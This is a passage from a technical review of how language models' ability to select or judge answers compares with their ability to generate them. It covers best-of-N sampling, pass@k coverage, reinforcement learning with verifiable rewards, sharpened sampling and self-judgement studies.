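A gain of 10 points in accuracy therefore corresponds to a win rate of 55 per cent. Choosing the better of two samples can add at most 25 points, so even a perfect selector cannot exceed a win rate of 62.5 per cent on the synthetic tasks. A win rate of 60 per cent would mean nearly perfect selection on the addition task but fairly modest selection on summarisation.

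### What the gaps showed

The G–D gap was positive except where the models could not do the task at all, so there were no good answers to select. A positive gap is easy to achieve, because any discriminator better than chance produces one. In summarisation the G–D gap may have grown slightly with model size, while the C–D gap stayed about the same. The C–D gap may have shrunk as models improved on most synthetic tasks, but the trend was the opposite on RACE. The team found no clear sign that critiques were catching up with discrimination.

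The negative C–D gaps probably arise because the checker helps C but not D, rather than because the model can explain more than it can detect. On the synthetic tasks, the program rejects every critique of a right answer, because a right answer has no flaw to name. Suppose that the model names a real flaw in a share $h$ of wrong answers, and that ties are broken at random. Given one right and one wrong answer, C then picks the right one with probability $(1+h)/2$, which can't fall below one half. On RACE, if one of the two questions has a wrong answer, a blind guess at the critique is valid one time in six, so C would pick the right answer 58 per cent of the time with no understanding of the text.

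Saunders and colleagues describe this as a bit of search against ground truth, and suspect it explains the negative gaps. They suggest replacing the checker with the model's own estimate of whether a critique is helpful. This would make the comparison fairer, but they did not try it on the synthetic tasks.

### Do models know of flaws that they do not state?

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary of the research for a general audience, takes the positive gap in summarisation to mean that models know about problems they "can't or don't articulate". The research paper says only that they may have such knowledge.

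Selection improved when the model wrote eight critiques per summary and kept the one it scored as most helpful, and it improved again when a person saw all eight. Both versions still seemed to fall short of the discriminator, even with help from a human checker. This is one argument for the stronger reading, because it suggests that the discriminator's score contains some information about quality that even several critiques do not convey.

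That information need not be about particular flaws. The team notes that the discriminator might recognise a labeller's writing style and learn that this labeller's answers tend to attract criticism. The models learned to summarise by imitating many labellers, so a sample could resemble one labeller more than another.

A further experiment helps with this objection. Labellers wrote pairs of answers, one honest and one deliberately misleading, with a flaw that was hard to find. The same person wrote both answers in a pair, so recognising the author would not help to choose between them. The largest model still picked the honest answer more reliably with its discriminator than with its critiques, however many critiques it wrote. But no human checked these critiques, and they were weighted by the model's helpfulness score, which may favour trivial complaints. For a summary of a politician's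 views on human rights, the highest-scoring critique was that "principals" should be "principles".

The models also had more practice at judging than at critiquing, because the summarisation data contained about 31,000 judgements of whether an answer had a flaw but only about 15,000 written critiques. The labellers who supplied the ground truth missed flaws. In a separate experiment on longer texts, they criticised 54 per cent of model-written summaries unaided and 78 per cent when they could see the model's critiques. A discriminator trained on such labels may partly learn what labellers notice, and the same kind of labeller then grades the answers it chooses.

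The C–D gap is good evidence that the discriminator's score predicts labellers' opinions better than the critiques do. It is weaker evidence that the model has specific knowledge it fails to state, and it gives no reason to think the model is hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues point out that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance without being able to say how.

### A linear probe as the selector

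Their discriminators learned from tens of thousands of labels, and training changed the whole model. In *Q-Probe*, Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) left the model unchanged and trained only a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the model's internal layers. For Code-LLaMA-7B, an open code-writing model, the probe had 4,096 dimensions and took a few seconds to train.

To use the probe, they sampled 48 programs for each problem, ran each one through the model together with the problem, and computed a score $Q$ from the 26th layer. They then chose one program with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where $\beta$ was 0.1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N. They prove that, as the number of samples grows, the distribution of chosen programs approaches the one that maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times its divergence from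 the original model.

The training data came from 464 problems in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. A program scored 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The table shows success rates on MBPP's held-out problems and on HumanEval, a benchmark the probe was not trained on.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.38 | 0.30 |
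| Fine-tuning on successful programs | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Selection by asking the model to judge | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Selection by a fine-tuned reward model | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Selection by the best linear probe | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| At least one of 48 samples correct | 0.76 | 0.77 |

On MBPP, the probe gained 17 points out of a possible 47 over a random sample. Greedy decoding gained 9 points without any selector. About half of the probe's gain might therefore come from avoiding mistakes that random sampling introduced, so greedy decoding is the fairer baseline for testing whether selection reveals something new. Over that baseline, the probe gained 8 points on MBPP and 4 on HumanEval.

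The probe's training method also mattered. Two versions predicted each program's reward separately and reached 0.38 and 0.40 on MBPP. The version in the table learned by comparing programs for the same problem. Li and colleagues found that the first two versions' scores followed the average difficulty of each problem more closely than the third's did, which helps to predict rewards but not to choose between programs. The success rates of these two versions fell slightly as the number of samples rose. Tracking problem difficulty is the error that led Saunders and colleagues to prefer best-of-N over accuracy, and here it measurably reduced performance.

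### Does fitting the selector add knowledge?

Training the linear probe on test results must have helped, because asking the same model to judge its programs raised success by only 2 points. But the probe could learn from those results only which combination of the model's existing features predicts success. It cannot compute new features, so it could not have found information about correctness unless the layer already held some.

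Two comparisons suggest that most of the useful information was already in the model. Training on only 50 problems was enough to reach about 0.40 on MBPP. The fine-tuned reward model, which had more freedom to learn from the labels, did worse than the probe, though that comparison is confounded because the two selectors also differed in how they trained and how they chose. The probe probably learned more than the conventions of MBPP, because it also produced a gain on HumanEval, whose problems have a somewhat different format. It could still have learned to spot something simple, such as unfinished code. Li and colleagues left the question of what their probes detect to future work.

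When the selector uses features from another model, the gain from best-of-N may reflect that model's information rather than the generator's. OpenAI's API gave no access to the internal layers of GPT-3.5, so the researchers sampled programs from it and scored them with a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Code-LLaMA. Success on MBPP rose from 0.65 to 0.69, but this gain does not show whether GPT-3.5 could have recognised the better programs itself. When the researchers used features from a general-purpose text model instead, the linear probes gained at most one point. The useful features therefore seem to depend on knowledge of code, which Code-LLaMA supplied.

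Li and colleagues also trained a probe on about 40,000 pairs of replies labelled with human preferences, using a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. GPT-4 compared the replies the probe chose with the ones people had preferred. The win rate rose from 38 to 50 per cent, close to the 51 per cent from KTO, a method that fine-tunes the model on preferences. Adding a probe to the KTO model raised its win rate to 55 per cent, so selection still helped after fine-tuning. It is less clear that the model could already recognise what people prefer than that it could recognise whether a program works. The probe may have learned from the labels which of several recognisable qualities people like.

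### Newer models and selectors without training

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured a similar gap without fitting a selector. They used base models, which have had no training in following instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and then scored them, guided by a few examples in the prompt. The gap was the accuracy of the answers whose scores passed a threshold minus the accuracy of all the answers. The researchers reported results at the thresholds that worked best, so the answer key still had a small influence.

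On school and competition mathematics, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models under nearly every scoring method. For larger models, the plain gap showed no steady trend. A relative version divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. When models reasoned before scoring, this relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute.

That rise does not by itself show better discrimination. For example, a verifier might always accept 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If the generator is right 10 per cent of the time, filtering raises accuracy to 18 per cent, a relative gap of 9 per cent. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, filtering raises accuracy to 75 per cent, a relative gap of 38 per cent. The relative gap is larger in the second case only because the generator is more accurate. A better test in the same study kept the generator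 fixed and changed the verifier. The gap grew with the size of the verifier, so larger models did judge the same answers better. With the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the generator improved, which Song and colleagues attributed to errors becoming harder to detect.

The results also varied with the task. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 9 per cent and gained 17 points from selection, while the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing. A finished sudoku is easy to check in principle, but a model must still be able to do the check. On trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model gained less than one point, even though the largest answered 41 per cent correctly.

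When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-1.5 models on the selected answers, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds. Some of the improvement came from learning to format answers as the benchmark required rather than from better answers, which is why two of the models gained more accuracy than selection had offered.

Best-of-N can also measure discrimination in creative writing, which has no right answers, because it needs only a judge of quality. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair, and choose the story that won most often. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the chosen stories beat single samples from N = 2 onwards, and the margin grew with N and was larger for the 8B model at every N. No human labels were used to train the selector for this test, so it measures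 the models' own discrimination more directly than Saunders and colleagues' test did. But agreement with GPT-5.2 could partly reflect tastes that language models share. The human evaluation tested a further step, in which the team trained the 4B model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. The researchers had written the criteria that the judge applied, so some of that improvement came from their idea of a good story.

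Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) reached a conclusion in *The Future of Facts* that seems to contradict the trivia result. They trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the right answer. At some points in training, they judged answers with accuracy well above chance but produced almost no right ones. GPT 5.4 and models from Google's Gemini 3 family showed a similar pattern on past share prices and basketball scores. The gap between judging and producing answers appeared on sparsely covered events and closed on well-covered ones.

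Davidson and colleagues showed each model the right answer and a wrong alternative that the researchers had chosen, whereas Song and colleagues showed each model only its own answers. If a model almost never writes the right answer, best-of-N rarely has a right answer to select, so the gain stays near zero however well the model would recognise that answer if someone else supplied it. A model's own mistakes may also be harder for it to reject than wrong answers chosen by a researcher, because they are answers it already rates as likely.

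## Repeated sampling with a known right answer: code and mathematics

Code and mathematics are the easiest subjects for counting how often a model's samples are correct, because unit tests or an answer key can check thousands of samples with little effort.

### Codex: coverage and choice

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems they wrote by hand, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 70.2 per cent at least once. Extra samples could partly make up for a weaker model. GPT-J, an open model half the size, solved 11.6 per cent with one sample and 27.7 per cent with 100, almost matching Codex's single-sample score.

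The team then fine-tuned Codex on correct standalone functions to make Codex-S, which solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with one sample. Choosing from 100 samples the one to which the model gave the highest mean log-probability per token raised this by about 7 points, to 44.5 per cent. Choosing with the unit tests instead raised it by about 40 points, to 77.5 per cent.

All these samples used a temperature of 0.8, which is better for getting at least one correct program among many samples than for getting a single sample right, so part of the 7-point gain may only offset noise that the high temperature introduced. The remaining 33 points show that Codex-S often wrote a working program that ranking by mean log-probability did not select. Another score from the same model might have selected working programs more often.

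### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used far more samples, up to 10,000 per problem on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs and competitive programming (CodeContests). On SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to fix real bugs in software projects, they allowed 250 attempts. The table gives three of their results.

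| Model and task | One sample (%) | Coverage (%) | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02 | 7.1 | 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27 | 57 | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9 | 56 | 250 |

For most models and tasks, coverage $c$ after $k$ samples roughly followed $c \approx \exp(ak^b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each curve. On a plot of coverage against the logarithm of $k$, models from the same family had curves with similar shapes, shifted sideways because larger models needed fewer samples to reach the same coverage. To move from one level of coverage to another, a small model and a large one therefore had to multiply their number of samples by about the same factor.

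DeepSeek, the weaker model, solved 56 per cent of SWE-bench Lite with 250 attempts per problem and tests used to identify which attempt worked. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent, but the two scores are not directly comparable because that system had only one attempt. With five attempts per problem, DeepSeek solved 29.6 per cent for 10.80 dollars in total, while GPT-4o solved 24.0 per cent for 39 dollars with one attempt per problem. A developer would save that money only if the tests already existed.

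GSM8K and MATH come with answer keys, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three selectors that work without a key: a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 samples to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Over the same range, the selector that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent accuracy. All three levelled off at around 100 samples.

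Majority voting was bound to fail here, because an answer that appears a few times in 10,000 samples can't win a vote. The reward model could have picked a rare right answer, but only by scoring it above thousands of wrong ones. It was also a separate network, so its failure is weak evidence that Llama couldn't have recognised the right answers itself.

### Luck, faulty keys and unreliable tests

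The title *Large Language Monkeys* refers to the theorem that a monkey typing at random forever will eventually produce any given text. Even with only 10,000 samples, a model can easily get a competition mathematics problem right by luck, because many of the answers are small whole numbers that random guessing would produce far more often than once in 10,000 attempts.

Pythia-160M's 57 per cent on MATH is therefore weak evidence of mathematical skill. All eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, scored zero on CodeContests after the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because Pythia saw less code in training. A whole program is also much harder to guess than a number, so the two results are consistent with a model that has little ability in either subject.

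The evidence for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is better. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its GSM8K solutions whose final answers matched the key, and judged more than 90 per cent of them sound. On the five problems where at most a tenth of its samples were right, they read 15 solutions and found 11 sound and 1 unsound. The other 3 were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got credit for that problem because it sometimes gave the key's wrong answer. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so this was the only GSM8K problem it was scored as failing.

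Unit tests can also give wrong results. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 per cent of the problems had tests that could pass or fail the same program on different runs. If each faulty program had a 1 per cent chance of passing such a test, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one of 250 faulty programs passed. Brown and colleagues removed these problems and found similar overall results, so the effect was small here. In CodeContests, by contrast, 35 of the 122 problems with known correct Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions. A model could therefore need to write several correct programs before one happened to produce the exact output specified in the tests.

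Even when the successes are genuine, a success rate of 1 in 10,000 is useful only with a checker. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can find the valid proof and discard the rest, so the model and the checker together can prove the theorem. The model alone would give its user a wrong proof 9,999 times out of 10,000. Random changes filtered by a test can also produce a working program without any part of the process understanding it, so coverage alone can't show whether a model has a skill it rarely uses or just produces outputs varied enough that some are correct.

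### Can a small model match a large one?

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (NAACL 2025), Song, Wang and colleagues found that the result depended on which selector they used. They sampled many answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared its results with those of GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model at the time. They selected answers with an answer key or tests, which they call the oracle, and with two existing reward models. The table gives percentages, and its reward-model figures come from whichever of the two did better.

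| Benchmark | Llama, greedy | Llama, average sample | Reward model | Oracle | GPT-4-Turbo, average sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, 32 samples | 47.8 | 50.7 | 63.9 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K, 128 samples | 67.6 | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.3 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval, 128 samples | 58.5 | 31.8 | 62.2 | 92.1 | 84.1 |

The small model scored higher on all three benchmarks with the oracle, but only on GSM8K with the reward models. The oracle's result on MMLU-Redux means very little. Each exam question in that set has four options, so 32 random guesses would include the right one 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with Llama's 90.3 per cent.

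On HumanEval, the reward model appears to double Llama's success compared with the average sample, but it gains less than 4 points over greedy decoding. The average sample is a low baseline here because sampling at a temperature of 1 badly hurt Llama's programming. On GSM8K, by contrast, the reward model gained 18 points over greedy decoding, so selection did find correct answers that greedy decoding missed.

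Song, Wang and colleagues found that greedy decoding beat the average sample on most of their benchmarks. In one example, Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered a school mathematics question correctly by greedy decoding but got it wrong in 89 per cent of 128 samples. A low success rate among samples therefore doesn't prove that the default answer is wrong, and researchers need to check it before they call an ability hidden.

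The example also shows that faulty reasoning can reach the right answer. A boy pays 60 dollars for ten karate classes, and the question is how many he can miss before the cost exceeds 10 dollars per class. He must attend six, so he can miss four. The greedy answer divides 60 by 10 to get a price of 6 dollars per class, then wrongly subtracts that price from the number of classes, 10, to get "4 classes". This matches the answer key, so it counts as correct, as it would in any of the studies that check only the final answer.

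### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Coverage became central to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve more reliably those it could already solve. In RLVR, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks them and rewards the correct ones, and training makes those more probable. GRPO, a common version, compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. RLVR makes a model's single answers much more accurate.

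*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. The problems covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, and most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models caught up and usually passed them as the number of samples grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 samples.

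The table shows one of their GRPO training runs on the 7-billion-parameter model. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad problems, and the training problems also came from it. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems from another source.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 sample (%) | Omni-MATH, 256 samples (%) | MATH500, 1 sample (%) | MATH500, 256 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
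| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME24, a set from an American mathematics competition. The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19, all of which were among those 23. Of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those 20. On two AIME24 problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions as high a probability per token as its own more likely solutions. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, and that the base models limited what this training achieved.

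A comparison with distillation, in which a small model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, supports their reading. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model had coverage well above its base model's at every number of samples. Coverage can therefore rise when a model learns something new, so the lack of a rise after reinforcement learning is more informative.

The gaps at 256 samples are often small, though. After 150 steps, the trained model was ahead by one point on MATH500, or five problems. Yue and colleagues tested six training algorithms for a similar length of time. At 256 samples, three matched or slightly beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six beat it on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These figures fit the claim that training adds little coverage, but not the paper's broader statement that base models consistently surpass trained ones as the number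 of samples increases.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the base model's extra successes may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. A base model gives more varied answers than one trained with reinforcement learning, so it has more chances to be right by accident.

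Yue and colleagues anticipated this. They asked the base model to answer the AIME24 problems without any working, and removed those it got right occasionally, which they considered easy to guess. The 18 remaining problems showed a similar pattern. They then read the solutions to the hardest of these, which a model got right less than 5 per cent of the time. The base model had solved seven, of which five had at least one sound solution and one was unclear. The trained model had solved six, of which four had a sound solution. On GSM8K, each model had solved 25 of the hardest problems. The base model had a sound solution for 24 of them and the trained model for 23.

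These checks show that the base model's rare successes often involve real reasoning. Differences of one problem are too small to establish that it solves more problems than the trained model by sound reasoning. The programming results are better evidence for that, as Yue and colleagues point out, because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing.

Checking the reasoning by hand is also harder than it sounds. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up a valid equation, but it adds the numbers of owners to get 1,924 when the total is 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 when the sum is 905. Both results are too small by 100, so the errors cancel and the model reaches the right answer of 73. If it had made only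 the first mistake, its answer would not have been a whole number. A reader might still give the solution credit because the method is sound, even though the model reached the right answer by luck.

### Longer training and problems that the base model never solves

A second reply is that the training runs were too short. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers on this side of the dispute hold that reinforcement learning can discover new solutions, given unfamiliar problems and enough time. In the table above, longer training made coverage worse, but a run of 450 steps on one set of problems doesn't show what would happen over much longer runs. Yue and colleagues found that drawing 32 training samples per problem instead of 8 slightly improved coverage, and they left open whether larger-scale training would eventually raise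 coverage above the base model's.

The number of training samples matters because training can only reinforce a right answer that appears. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) states the common view that high pass@k means a solution is within the model's sampling distribution and can therefore be learned through training, but this depends on how often the solution appears. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a batch of eight samples will contain a success only 3 per cent of the time. In the other 97 per cent, all eight samples fail, while updates from easier problems make the model's output less varied.

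*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) presents a theory in which coverage falls because training commits to the wrong approach based on a limited number of samples. It argues that sharpening helps on easy problems, while problems at the edge of the model's ability need training that preserves variety.

The clearest test for a new ability is to look at problems that the base model never solves. The survey describes a proof that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the model can't generate any correct answer. Almost no answer is strictly impossible, so in practice this limit depends on the number of attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and sampled new answers to them after each pass through the training data. Some of these problems became solvable during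 training, both among problems like those in the training set and on a separate benchmark. Over time, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.

Some of those gains would appear without any training, because a problem that the base model solves once in a few hundred attempts can easily go unsolved in one batch of 256 and be solved in the next. Sampling the base model again on the same problems would show how much of the gain came from this. The paper's second experiment, in which the researchers restricted training updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, avoids this difficulty. Coverage at 256 samples rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is better evidence that training can extend what a model solves within a given number of attempts.

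Two other studies also suggest that the outcome depends on how a model is trained and on what. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary training sometimes raised and sometimes lowered coverage at 256 samples, leaving it slightly below the base model's on average. Training on problems chosen near the edge of the model's current ability improved coverage more consistently. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that could use tools over several rounds. On one class of tasks, the trained model was slightly behind with one attempt, at 33.5 per cent against 36.3, but ahead with 64 attempts, at 81 per cent against 77.

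That is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues reported, and the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. But the lead was only 4 points, and on the study's mathematics problems the models differed by up to 5 points, with none consistently ahead. The result would be more convincing if it held on more kinds of task.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as an ability. Suppose that training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.4 per cent to 80 per cent. Judged by coverage at 1,000 samples, the model could already solve the problem, so training added nothing. For someone who needs one answer and has no checker, the problem went from practically unsolvable to mostly solved. The 200-fold increase in probability is 7.6 bits, which is little compared with the information in a full solution. Yue and colleagues so have a good case that most of the solution came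 from the base model, but it doesn't follow that the base model was already competent at the problem.

### Training for the best of k

If ordinary training loses coverage because it rewards each answer separately, a different objective might preserve it. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model with both kinds of objective. Ordinary GRPO, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward, raised single-sample success on CodeContests from 21.1 to 25.7 per cent and lowered coverage at 128 samples from 54.1 to 51.6 per cent. When a program earned a reward only by passing every test, single-sample success fell to 9.2 per cent and coverage to 22.7 per cent. Coverage can therefore fall without any gain in single-sample success, because a poor reward can damage both.

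Their alternative maximises max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. For each problem the model writes n solutions. The method credits each solution with the highest reward in every set of k that includes it, averaged over all possible sets of k. Suppose n is 8, k is 4 and each solution is either right or wrong. If only one of the eight is right, it earns a credit of 0.50 and each wrong one earns 0.21. If four are right, each earns 0.50 and each wrong one earns 0.49, because nearly every set that includes a wrong solution also includes a right one. Training therefore reinforces a rare success strongly and common successes very little, which leaves more variety in the model's answers.

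Bagirov and colleagues report that their method scores up to 3.7 points higher on max@k than the methods they compared it with. Because their reward gives credit for partly working programs, a higher max@k doesn't always mean more solved problems. The gain does suggest that the choice of objective causes part of the lost coverage.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If training mostly makes likely solutions likelier, changing only how one samples from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampling each complete response in proportion to its probability raised to a power α. With α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. Unlike best-of-N by log-probability, this still leaves some chance for less likely responses.

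It also differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. In the toy example from the first section, the right answer was the most probable one, at 36 per cent, but it began with the less likely first token. A temperature of 0.25 raises each token's probability to the fourth power, which favours the more likely first token and lowers the right answer's chance to 16 per cent. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power instead increases it to 51 per cent.

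These sharpened probabilities can't be computed directly, because that would require adding up a term for every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It keeps or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns to the old and new versions, corrected for how likely the rewriting step was to produce each. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block. The method uses no answer key or reward model, and needs about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

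The table gives the share of right answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GRPO model was trained only on competition mathematics.

| Method | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

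On MATH500, GRPO training raised accuracy by 29 points over ordinary sampling from the base model. Without that training, sharpened sampling raised it by 25 points, and a low temperature alone raised it by 19, about two-thirds of the apparent effect of training. Karan and Du chose α = 4 because it worked best, so the test results somewhat influenced the method, but accuracy changed little for any α above 2.

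This is stronger evidence about the generator than coverage is, because each method gave a single answer and nothing outside the model helped to choose it. The model's own probabilities must therefore have favoured right answers on many of these problems. The comparison is less informative for Phi-3.5-mini, where sharpened sampling scored 73.2 per cent on HumanEval and GRPO scored 13.4 per cent. The model had scored 21.3 per cent before GRPO trained it on mathematics, so part of the gap reflects the harm that training did to its programming.

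Karan and Du also measured coverage on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With a few samples, sharpened sampling covered more problems than either the base model or GRPO. With many samples, the base model caught up with sharpened sampling, while GRPO levelled off below both.

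## Asking the same model to judge what it produced

Sharpened sampling relies on the probabilities a model gives to its answers as it writes them. One can also show a model a finished answer and ask whether it is right, or show it several and ask which is best. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to make such judgements, but most people who ask a model to check its work use one without that training. Studies of models without it disagree about whether they judge answers worse than they write them, about equally well, or better.

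### Choosing from a list of options

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading, summarisation, common sense and inference. In one version of each task, the model or person wrote an answer, and paid workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model or person had to pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people but was worse at picking the right one. This was true of both models on 7 datasets.

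The paradox is that models seem to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. This hypothesis compares models with people, so it can hold even when a model selects better than it writes. For example, it would hold if a person and a model both wrote acceptable answers 80 per cent of the time, but the person picked the right option 95 per cent of the time and the model 85 per cent.

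On XSUM, a summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the other options were about something else, but only 19 per cent of the time when they contained subtle errors. That is worse than guessing if there were five or fewer options. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 may have done badly because people had written the right answers. In a separate comparison, workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones for being longer, more elegant and more informative, so a model may reject a right answer that is unlike what it would write.

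In a second experiment, the models answered questions about texts they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three people spend years sketching designs for a house before one of them draws the final plan. When the researchers asked how many designs the characters had sketched, GPT-4 replied that the story mentioned only one. The models often made such mistakes, and human readers did better on the same texts. West and colleagues assumed that people would answer almost perfectly about their own writing, but they did not test this.

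### Choosing among the model's own answers

In best-of-N sampling, the wrong options are the model's own mistakes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, therefore had each model choose from several answers that it had sampled itself. They scored the chosen answer and a random one from the same set in the same way, and took the difference:

$$\text{DG-Diff} = S_{\text{disc}} - S_{\text{gen}}$$

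This is the generator-discriminator gap, except that the model gives the number of the answer it chooses instead of scoring each answer. They tested 14 models on school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended instructions (MT-Bench). The table gives some of their results and those for two FLAN models they tested separately.

| Model | GSM8K, random answer (%) | GSM8K, chosen answer (%) | TriviaQA, random answer (%) | TriviaQA, chosen answer (%) |
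|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2 | 8.6 | 37.1 | 20.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 | 94.3 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 13.3 | 14.4 | 28.7 | 34.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | 21.6 | 22.1 | 52.7 | 56.9 |

Among the 14 models, the gain from choosing was statistically significant in only two cases, both on TriviaQA. Giving LLaMA-2 Chat models more worked examples, or examples that included reasoning, made little difference. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them.

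That conclusion is reasonable for the weaker models, but the stronger models' results fit a small advantage just as well. The tests started from the assumption that a model's choice is no better than a random answer, and failing to reject that assumption doesn't show that it is true. The four models that the researchers name as among their strongest gained in 14 of 15 comparisons, usually by only a point or two. Part of that gain may come from the settings, because the models sampled their answers at random but chose among them greedily. If a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and chooses the answer it is most likely to give, it will be right whenever that answer is on the list, without checking anything.

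A model can also judge its answers well and still gain little from choosing among them, because most were right to begin with. GPT-4-turbo was already right 93.6 per cent of the time on GSM8K, so even selecting with an answer key could have added at most 6.4 points.

A preference for one position can't explain the large losses, such as the 17 points LLaMA-2 7B lost on TriviaQA. The options were in random order, so a model that always chose the first one would do as well as a random pick. The researchers scored an unreadable choice as if the model had picked its worst answer, but such choices were often under 5 per cent of the total. Unless LLaMA-2 7B produced far more of them, it must have tended to prefer its wrong answers.

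### Judging one answer at a time

In *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that judging is easier than writing even for small models. They asked three FLAN-T5 models to write sentences using given sets of words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". People judged the sentences, and the model that wrote each one judged whether it met the requirements.

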